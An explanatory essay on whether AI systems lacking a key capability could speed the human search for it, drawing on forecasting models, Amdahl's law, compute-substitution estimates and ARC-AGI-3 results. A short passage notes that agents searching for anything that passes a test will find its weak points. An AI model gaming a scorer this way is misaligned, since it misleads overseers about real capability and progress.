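# Whether AI systems lacking a key capability can help discover that capability

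## What is the disagreement about?

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most research and other work at least as well as people, depend partly on whether today's methods lack something essential. Some forecasters expect more computing power and steady refinement to be enough, while others think at least one substantial idea is still missing. If AI falls short of human researchers because it lacks one such idea, can existing systems help find it sooner?

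Some people expect AI to do so much of the research that humans will discover the missing capability sooner. Critics answer that discovering it may require that same capability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, observe that even forecasters with the same training, employer and data disagree widely on the timing of AGI. They list the limits of current approaches among the points on which forecasts differ.

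A missing capability is an ability that current AI systems lack, or have only weakly, and would need to match people across research and other work. A near-human system matches skilled people on many research tasks but not all. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, running code and using tools toward a goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents at the company independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It puts the figure at 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

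### Three claims

People who argue about this often run together three claims that predict different things.

One possibility is that AI could find the missing capability alone. An automated researcher, an agent that carries out research without a person directing each step, would pick the problem, have the idea and recognise that it worked. If so, we would expect new AI models to start to contain important ideas that came from agents working on questions no person chose. We would also expect experts to accept agents' work on problems that have no answer key, and adding agents to speed up the discovery even if the number of human researchers stays the same.

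A more modest claim is that AI could speed up the people looking for the missing idea. They would still supply the idea, or at least recognise it, but they could test a hunch in a day instead of a week, and so test more of them. The benefit then depends on the speed-up, the factor by which AI shortens the time a given amount of research takes. If people would need ten years to find the idea unaided, a speed-up of two on the relevant work would cut that to five, but speeding up only other work would still leave it at ten.

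That last case is the claim that AI makes little difference to the search. It could be true even if AI transformed a laboratory's daily work. Researchers would write more code, run more experiments and improve existing methods, but new kinds of method would not arrive any faster. Counts of activity therefore cannot distinguish this claim from the claim that AI speeds people up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, shows the difficulty. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, and OpenAI did not expect overall progress to keep pace with such measures.

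It is not always clear whether a person or an AI came up with an idea. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la …* (2026) recounts what OpenAI's researchers told the company about the origin of ideas in two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining (the first stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working ideas out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his or her own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Their colleagues in later-stage training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for both models. This is still AI speeding people up, since people set the research priorities and judged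 the results. The evidence is also thin, because it consists of a few employees' recollections about improvements to an existing line of models, and it comes from the company that makes the agent.

### What might be missing

The usual candidates for the missing capability are genuine novelty, research judgment and learning from few examples.

Novelty means having an idea that is more than a variation on known ones. In 2017, researchers proposed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which dropped the word-by-word processing that earlier language networks relied on. Tuning the settings of those earlier networks would not have produced it. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who named novelty among the obstacles to automating their work. All eight expected automation over the next five years to focus mainly on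 coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

Research judgment, often called research taste, is skill at choosing problems and experiments, interpreting results and dropping approaches that are failing. It matters most in work that lasts weeks, where early choices compound. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which agents had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing, to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then quickly discarded them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The papers' original authors rejected both results.

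People can learn from few examples, as when someone who already drives picks up parallel parking in an afternoon. Language models learn by adjusting their weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in the network, and developers fix those weights before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why: training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A released model can keep notes and look them up, but a user's correction doesn't change its weights. Continual learning, in which a model would keep updating itself over time, remains an open problem, and experts disagree about how hard it is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a major bottleneck that would last for years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thought the problem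 was easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, a mid-2026 interview with the researcher, still presents it as unsolved.

Learning from a few examples and retaining what was learned are different abilities, and a system might have one without the other. A model can work out the rules of a new game from a few moves in its context but retain none of what it learned in its weights afterward.

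### Absent, or only weak

Much of the argument depends on whether the capability is wholly absent or present but weak and costly, because money and patience can make up for a weak capability but not an absent one. Suppose an agent produces a worthwhile idea with probability *p* at each independent attempt. The chance of at least one worthwhile idea in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a hundred, 300 attempts give a chance of about 95%. If *p* is zero, the chance remains zero however many attempts the agent makes.

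The formula overestimates the agents in two ways. It assumes that someone can pick out the good idea from the other 299, which is easy with a scorer (a program or formal check that grades a proposed solution without human judgment) and hard without one. It also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. *Does AI speed up research?* (2026) instead compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had overlooked, but can't reach the rest. The essay estimates that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but that a second run did not yield another week's worth.

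It is hard to tell from test results whether a capability is absent or only weak. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments with no instructions, where the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. Chollet (2026), which introduced the test in March, reported that people could solve all of the environments while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. The paper first gave the best launch score as 0.37%, and an April revision gave it as 0.50%.

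The scoring penalizes inefficiency severely, so those numbers don't necessarily show that the capability is absent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is the square of a ratio, the number of actions a good human player needs divided by the number the AI needs. A system that finishes in 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. A score near zero can therefore come from a system that never works out the game or from one that does but takes far more actions than a person would.

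The record was 7.8% until July, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, according to the organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is the score to use when comparing companies' models. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which let it use OpenAI's own features for keeping its reasoning from one step to the next.

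Some of the apparent incapacity had thus come from the set-up. OpenAI had found the same thing in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the company's harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories.

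Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had guessed that machines would still use more actions than people, even after they could finish the games. But with OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. It was still expensive, at about $26,000 for a run on the standard harness, while human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

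So any statement that AI lacks some capability needs a date and a description of the test. A good test result can also overstate what AI can do. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did only about as well as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way it scored below the earlier Opus 4.8. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. Open-ended research is very different from these games because it has no scorer, and the researcher must decide what counts as progress.

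### The steps of a research project

A machine-learning project has several steps, and AI agents are much better at some than at others, so "Can AI do research?" is too coarse a question.

Suppose a team wants language models to keep learning after release. It has already made a research decision by choosing that problem over all the others that compete for the same people and processors. The team then needs an idea. One real example is Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes. It pairs a main network whose weights stay fixed with a small memory module that adjusts its own weights whenever something surprising comes in. Next, somebody writes the code, including a test in which the model learns a new task and then repeats the old ones. To run the experiments, the team gets processor time, launches the training runs and watches for faults. It then interprets the results. If the model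 still does well on the old tasks, the module may be the reason, or the new task may have been too similar to the old ones to interfere with them. Finally, the team decides whether to try a larger model, alter the module or give up on it, and the process starts again.

Owen's interviews give a view from 2024 of which steps would be automated. OpenAI's two reports show what had happened by autumn 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds the success rates for analysis and infrastructure. The percentages are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded without help.

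| Step | Expectation in 2024 | Agents at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Harder to automate | High-level planning a minimal share of agents' output |
| Form an idea | Harder for the idea itself, unclear for detailed plans | People supplied most of the central ideas |
| Write code | Easier for prototypes and debugging, unclear for efficiency at large scale | 43% for research infrastructure, 25% for code that serves models |
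| Run experiments | Easier for monitoring, unclear for organising large runs | 79% for monitoring runs, 35% for launching them |
| Interpret results | Harder to automate | 58% for analysis |
| Decide what next | Unclear | People judged which results to pursue |

The analysis row in the table is surprising because the researchers interviewed in 2024 expected coding to be easier to automate than analysis, but agents at OpenAI did better on analysis than on either kind of coding. The interviewees may have misjudged which tasks are hard, but it is more likely that "analysis" covers different kinds of task. Finding which of twelve runs went wrong and judging whether the failure rules out the idea are both analysis, but people may delegate the first to an agent and do the second themselves. OpenAI cautions that its researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and that their choices shift over time.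 Its staff also still found agents weak in research judgment and in planning experiments.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer division, modelled on a US database that breaks jobs into tasks. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, splits the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. A rating of 2 means that AI assists, and 3 that it does large chunks of the task under close direction. AI can speed people up with only twos and threes across many tasks, but to find a missing capability on its own it would need ratings close to 5, including in deciding and designing. Epoch also cautions that AI systems might make progress by routes quite unlike human research, which a list based on human work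 would not capture.

The hours a research step takes are a poor guide to the value of automating it. Owen found that high-level planning takes researchers relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. Suppose that coding and running experiments take up four-fifths of a project and that agents cut that time to zero. The project would then take a fifth as long. Agents cannot achieve quite this much, because training runs need experimental compute (the processor time available for trying out ideas) however good the agent is. Even the full speedup would not fix a poor choice of problem, though it would leave the team more time to try another.

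## Why might near-human systems find the missing idea sooner?

The case for an earlier discovery does not require AI to think of the missing idea. It goes like this:

1. How soon someone finds the idea depends on how much research people get done.
2. Much of that research does not call for the missing capability.
3. AI can do that part of the work faster than people, and many copies can work at once.
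4. AI therefore shortens the expected wait for the idea.

Premise 2 holds for steps such as writing code and tracing faults, which take time but little originality. Premise 1 is weaker, because more research might not produce an idea any sooner if the idea depends on an unusual person seeing a problem in an unusual way.

### Who makes the argument

The blogger Scott Alexander comes closest to stating the whole argument, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He supposes that language models can never become AGI and asks how long the next advance of that size would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so his middle estimate for an equally large advance is nine more years. In the usual form of the rule, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years after *a* years is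 *a*/(*a* + *t*), which gives a 25% chance of an advance within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and growth will speed up again once AI systems contribute.

He doesn't estimate how much AI would contribute, and most of his argument would hold without that contribution. The same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer, and two past intervals are weak evidence for any rule.

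The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, describes the process in stages in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). AI first becomes able to replace a project's entire coding staff. Faster coding then speeds up research until AI's research judgment matches that of the best human researcher, at which point AI research no longer needs people. The model treats judgment as a skill that improves along with everything else, and it includes no separate search for a missing idea. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but he finds it especially plausible that they fall short on continual learning and on data efficiency, which is the ability to learn from fewer examples. He thinks human-level performance on each could be only a few years away, but says he doesn't know.

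In its December 2025 model, the group forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expected less help from AI that had not yet fully automated coding. This weakens the acceleration argument somewhat, because the argument depends on that help.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder version of the claim in his essay *Situational Awareness*. If models can already automate AI research, he predicts "the automated AI engineers themselves solving all the remaining bottlenecks" (quoted in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*). Davidson and Houlden also start from full automation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They give about a 60% chance that AI would then fit more than three years of progress into less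 than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years. If AI lacks research judgment or originality, those odds apply only after someone has found that capability.

Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model is more relevant because it includes AI speeding up research while people still do much of it. According to the AI Futures Project, the model built on a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for AGI. Davidson kept her method but divided AI research into many tasks and modelled the period between automating 20% and 100% of them.

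METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) relies even more on partial help from AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The note suggests that current trends will probably produce extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s even if AI never fully automates coding or surpasses people in research judgment.

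Statements from the laboratories can be much vaguer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that AI systems "can eventually help make even smarter AI systems". Someone could believe this and still expect a missing idea to take as long as ever to find. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether overall progress will accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research. It warns that new data may not settle the matter, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

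### Four ways AI could help

Near-human systems could most obviously save time by writing code. Researchers leave many ideas untried because building a fair test would take weeks and the idea will probably fail. When an agent can build the test overnight, those ideas become worth trying.

Agents also let each researcher run more experiments at once, since someone who used to look after two training runs can look after twenty. How much this helps depends on how well researchers rank their own hunches. If they already test the best ones first, the extra experiments go to less promising ideas. If they rank badly, the idea they need may be far down the list, and running ten times as many tests could help a great deal. Poor ranking seems more likely here than in routine work, because nobody knows what the missing idea looks like.

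A third possibility is that part of the idea is already in print. In 1962 Robert Gallager published a way of decoding error-correcting codes in which parts of the code repeatedly pass each other estimates of what the message was. Twenty years later Judea Pearl introduced belief propagation, a general method for reasoning with probabilities. David MacKay and Radford Neal did not point out in print that the two methods were the same until 1996. A system that had read everything could have shown Gallager's paper to anyone with a similar problem in the 1960s. That might not have been enough, because Gallager had not noticed how general his method was, and Pearl wanted exact answers and so at first confined himself to problems with a simple branching structure. Somebody still had to realise that an approximate version would work on a far wider range of problems.

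AI could also get more out of the same experimental compute by designing smaller tests, stopping hopeless runs early and making the software more efficient. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a laboratory that can predict how a method will behave in its largest model from runs a thousandth of the size. It could try a thousand methods with the compute needed for one full-sized run. Actual savings can be much smaller. Whitfill and Wu also cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1%.

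### How much shorter would the wait be?

Speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part originally took. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about computer programs in 1967, and it is now called Amdahl's law.

Suppose a search takes time *T* without AI. Step 1 takes a share *s*₁ of that time, and AI makes it *k*₁ times faster, so it now takes *s*₁*T*/*k*₁. Adding up the steps gives a new total of *T* × (*s*₁/*k*₁ + *s*₂/*k*₂ + …). Dividing the old time by the new one gives:

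overall speed-up = 1 / (*s*₁/*k*₁ + *s*₂/*k*₂ + …)

The table applies the formula to two invented cases. In both, people working alone would need 15 years on average to find the missing idea. AI makes coding ten times faster, doubles the speed of work that needs judgment, and doesn't speed up coming up with original ideas. The cases differ only in how much of the 15 years goes to each kind of work.

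| | Speed-up of the step | Mostly coding: share before | Share left | Mostly ideas: share before | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 60% | 6% | 30% | 3% |
| Judgment | 2 | 30% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Original ideas | 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Total | | 100% | 31% | 100% | 63% |
| Overall speed-up | | | 3.2 | | 1.6 |
| Expected wait | | 15 years | 4.7 years | 15 years | 9.5 years |

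Better coding agents would add little to either speed-up. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would rise only from 3.2 to 4 in the first case and from 1.6 to 1.7 in the second. If AI also made judgment instantaneous, the time needed for original ideas would still limit the speed-ups to 10 and 2, respectively. So a forecaster needs to know how much of the search is spent waiting for an idea. We can't learn this from timesheets at today's laboratories, because most of the work they record improves existing methods.

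The calculation assumes that each unit of research has the same chance of producing the discovery. A 15-year average wait then means a 28% chance of success within five years. The chance rises to 66% in the coding-heavy case and 41% in the idea-heavy one. The wait would shrink by the same factor even if the search became harder as it went on, provided the total research needed stayed the same. The assumption that a unit of AI-assisted research is as likely to produce the discovery as a unit of unaided research matters more. AI-assisted research would be less likely to produce it if many agents tried the same thing, or if researchers drifted toward problems that agents are good at.

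Amdahl's law also assumes that more of one step can't make up for less of another. Economic models of AI progress often assume the opposite, which Tadepalli (2026) criticises in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If enough ordinary research could always replace exceptional research, some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

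Tadepalli's own model lies between these extremes. Suppose AI can do a share *a* of research tasks in unlimited amounts. Research can then speed up by a factor of at most (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)), where *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When *σ* is zero, this is Amdahl's limit, so automating half the tasks could at most double the pace of research. When *σ* is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, automating half the tasks could increase the pace by a factor of almost six. Amdahl's law may therefore be too pessimistic if, for example, running many more experiments can partly compensate for a shortage of good ideas.

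In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, progress keeps accelerating without any more researchers or processors. But in the model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks steadily as AI improves. If one essential capability stayed missing, that share would stop shrinking, and the limit those tasks place on progress would stay the same.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the likely result a growth spurt. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a missing idea might well lie.

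The acceleration argument does not require a self-sustaining process. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress does not yet feed back strongly enough to sustain its own acceleration, but a constant 1.6-fold speed-up would still bring the discovery forward by more than five years in the idea-heavy case.

### Is experimental compute the real limit?

Agents can write a hundred experiments in a morning, but a laboratory may have enough processors to run only ten. The agents also need processors to run on. Suppose that in the coding-heavy case, waiting for training runs took up a fifth of the original 15 years, AI could not shorten this waiting, and the other steps shared the remaining time in the same proportions as before. The overall speed-up would fall from 3.2 to 2.2, and the expected wait for the missing idea would rise from 4.7 years to 6.7.

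Epoch AI has made this objection in more general terms, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, sets it out in order to answer it. The argument borrows a formula that economists use for factories:

*Y* = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*K* is compute, *L* is the amount of thinking that people and AI put into research, and *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, all set to 1 today. *ρ* measures how easily thinking can replace compute. When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks toward zero as *L* grows, so *Y* can never exceed (½)^(1/*ρ*), no matter how many automated researchers are added. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). The two inputs are substitutes when it is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one holds back the other.

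| Elasticity of substitution | *ρ* | Fastest possible progress, with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

Epoch took its example from a study of US manufacturing, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research is similar, progress on today's processors could be at most about six times faster.

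Forethought thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. Such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would multiply the supply of labour many thousands of times. AI researchers can also try an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. And researchers need experiments rather than processor time as such, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for training lets them run twice as many. Davidson concludes that the elasticity in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Even so, he gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

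Part of Davidson's case depends on having better researchers, so it does not carry over to near-human systems. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be at a company where every researcher was as good as the best employee than at one where every researcher was as good as the median. Their median guess was six times faster. A system with weak research judgment would instead add more ordinary researchers.

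Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They used 27 observations of wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so they could check how strongly the companies shifted from people toward processors. Their simpler model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking substitutes easily for compute. Their other model, which counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models, gives −0.10. Theory rules out a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding large experiments.

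The two models differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. If they do, more efficient algorithms don't help, because companies also use them to make their largest models more capable. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI processors, so the world can run fewer near-full-sized experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

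Whitfill and Wu's data can't be used to test that reply. They had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, a ratio of one to three, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which they warn could make their second estimate badly wrong. Even the 2024 figure is in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu both co-authored that later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

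Even under a limit that would rule out an intelligence explosion, researchers might find one idea much sooner. With Epoch's elasticity, ten times as much thinking and the same compute would make research about 2.4 times faster, which would cut a 15-year wait to about six years. This assumes that AI can supply every kind of thinking the research needs, so the speedup is an upper estimate for a system that lacks something important.

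The limit would also matter less if a small experiment can show that the missing idea works. Discovering belief propagation did not require better computers, since one can work through a small example by hand. Lifland thinks that once laboratories have plenty of automated labour, they may turn to research that needs more thinking and less compute. But some methods work only in large models. Training a model by rewarding correct chains of reasoning, for instance, requires a model that sometimes reaches the right answer. If the missing idea also needs a large model, a small experiment could lead researchers to reject it.

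## Does the search need the very capability that is missing?

The estimates so far assume that agents and people can divide the search between them. Critics doubt that the division can go far, because part of the search may require the very ability that AI lacks. If *C* stands for the missing capability, their argument runs:

1. Finding *C* includes at least one step that only a researcher who has *C* can take.
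2. Current AI lacks *C*.
3. So current AI cannot take that step.

If both premises are true, AI cannot find *C* alone, however many agents work on it.

AI could still help even if one step of the search requires *C*. People have *C*, so they could take that step themselves and leave the rest to agents. An assistant who could never have thought of relativity could still have checked Einstein's algebra. AI would be no help only if people couldn't take the step either, in which case nobody would find *C*.

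Even if one step of the search needs the missing capability, AI could still help a lot, depending on how long that step takes. By Amdahl's law, if agents did everything else instantly, they would save less than a tenth of the total time only if that step took up more than nine-tenths of it. A critic might well believe that it does, if they think discovery is mostly waiting for somebody to have the right idea.

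It also matters how often the search needs *C*. If researchers need it only for the initial idea, a productive afternoon's work by one person might give agents enough to do for months, but if they need it to judge every result, the agents will keep having to stop and wait for a person.

How plausible the first premise is depends on what *C* is. If *C* is originality, the premise is close to true by definition, since the search is for an idea that nobody has had. If *C* is learning from experience, the premise needs some defence, because designing a good learner is different from being one. The best defence is that research is a kind of learning from experience. Over a year, a researcher learns from a few dozen failed experiments what sort of thing doesn't work, while a system that retains nothing starts the second year knowing no more than it did a year earlier. This makes the premise plausible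 for long projects, but less so for an idea that takes a few weeks to find.

### Who makes the objection

Patel (2025) states the objection most bluntly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He has heard people who expect a rapid takeoff defend today's training methods as a way to build an AI researcher, a million copies of which would then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. People have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and Patel finds it "super implausible" that a system could discover it "while not having the basic learning capabilities that children have".

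Patel adds that the laboratories don't act as if they expected this to happen. They pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, though an automated researcher would not need such skills. This is weak evidence, because companies need products to sell in the meantime. Patel also grants that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once rather than separately for each customer.

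He argues against the claim that AI could find the missing capability alone. He thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years and expects AGI within a decade or two, but he doesn't estimate how much agents might help people get there.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a fairly simple learning algorithm underlies human intelligence, and that language models will never have it, whatever training or software people add to them. He expects language models to help people find it, but only in the way that Google Search and PyTorch (a library for building neural networks) already do.

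So Byrnes accepts that AI could speed people up somewhat, but his other guesses suggest why that might matter little. He expects the discovery to come from researchers playing with toy models, and he thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough to train the resulting AI to human level. If so, neither coding nor experimental compute holds the search back much, and nearly all of the wait is for the idea. But his conclusion depends heavily on his view of what language models can never do, which he says he will not argue for in that essay.

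Readers disagreed with him in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. One thought that language models would have to surpass human researchers before they could invent a better method, and saw no compelling reason to expect one within five or ten years if the models never do. Another pointed out that a training run that uses about as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime now costs about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years, so experiments on that scale are becoming affordable. On those grounds alone, this commenter would put the chance of success within ten years at no more than about 25%, but thought language models made the case stronger, because a new method could build on them even if they are not enough by themselves.

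Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, came to a similar view from writing code. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he described using coding models on nanochat, his program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a simple chatbot. He had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in sync during training, and the models kept suggesting the standard one instead. Models, he said, are "not very good at code that has never been written before", and building better models requires such code. This was one reason he expected AGI to take longer than many of his colleagues did.

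His complaint soon became outdated. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he later said that the models had crossed a threshold in December 2025, and that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. He may have been asking for more familiar programs by then, so this doesn't prove that the models can write something truly new. But it would be unwise to base the objection on what coding agents got wrong in 2025.

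Karpathy also sees AI as a continuation of older programming tools, such as compilers, which translate code into instructions a machine can run. Patel remarked that those tools made programmers more productive without causing an explosion of progress. A single discovery could still come sooner without such an explosion.

Other prominent sceptics make the weaker claim that something is missing. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. He thinks some principle of machine learning explains the difference between models and people, but he declined to share his opinions about what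 it is. One could agree with all of this and still expect agents to speed up the search.

According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but will not be a language model, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Neither view implies anything about how much AI will help people find the replacement. A low score on a test such as Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 can reveal a gap, but it doesn't show whether agents could help to close it.

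### Leaving the step to people

Most AI-assisted research already depends on people for the steps that AI does badly. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses five levels, from research done entirely by people (L0) to research that AI carries out from start to finish (L4). Even systems that connect every stage from the idea to the finished paper reach only L2, where AI does much of the work but people decide which lines of research to continue and whether the results are valid. According to the survey, current systems are strong at searching the literature, drafting and coding, but much weaker at checking results and rejecting poor ones.

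People may already have taken the hardest step, which is finding the right idea. Sutskever has his undisclosed principle, and *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that if progress with language models stalled, the leading laboratories would spend a few months trying alternatives they already have. If one of those proposals is right, most of the remaining work is building, testing and comparing, which agents can speed up a great deal.

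This division of labour fails when agents produce more than people can judge. If agents finish 100 experiments a day and a researcher can think properly about five, somebody has to choose which five. If an agent chooses them, the search again depends on the judgment that agents lack.

People may also be very slow at this step even though they are capable of it. They have always had *C*, yet after decades of work they still don't know how to give it to a machine. Sutskever's explanation is that in the 1990s people had good ideas, but their computers allowed only small demonstrations that convinced nobody. He thinks compute is less of an obstacle now. AlexNet, the image classifier that launched the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Today, he says, there are more companies than ideas. If he is right, the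 main shortage is now of ideas rather than compute, and finding ideas is the part of the search where agents can help least.

### Many trials and a scorer

An agent that can't tell a good idea from a bad one can still try thousands and keep whichever scores best. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* noted that the economy, nature and Lean (a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check) all reward solutions that nobody knew in advance.

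For this to work, the score has to track *C* reasonably well. If a fraction *p* of candidate methods have *C*, and a test passes all of them plus a fraction *f* of the others, then the share of passing methods that have *C* is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *p* is one in a thousand and *f* is 1%, about 11 of every 1,000 candidates pass, and one of those has *C*. If *f* is 10%, about 101 pass. Even a rough test could therefore save people most of the work of checking candidates.

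The real numbers would probably be worse, because agents searching for anything that passes the test will find its weak points, which raises *f*. Sutskever suspects that people already do something similar by hand, designing training tasks with the published tests in mind because they want good results on them. This would help explain why models do better on tests than in real use.

It's harder to find a loophole in a real job, but each trial is slow. If it took three months at a company to find out whether a model could learn a job the way a new employee does, 300 trials in a row would take 75 years. Running them all at once would require 300 companies willing to host a trial.

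### Doing it the slow way

A system that lacks an ability can sometimes get the same result by a slower method. Sutskever's example is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows straight away that something went wrong, whereas a system without a value function learns nothing until the game is over. Sutskever thinks value functions will make training more efficient, but developers could get the same results without them, "just more slowly".

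An agent that can't recognise dead ends early may still be practical, even though it has to do more work. If 99 of 100 research directions are dead ends and each takes a month to finish, a researcher who recognises a dead end after a tenth of the work can get through all 100 in about 11 months (99 × 0.1 + 1 = 10.9). An agent that has to finish every direction needs 100 months, so ten copies working in parallel could keep pace with the researcher by doing about nine times as much work in total. They would still need a person or a scorer to tell them which direction had succeeded.

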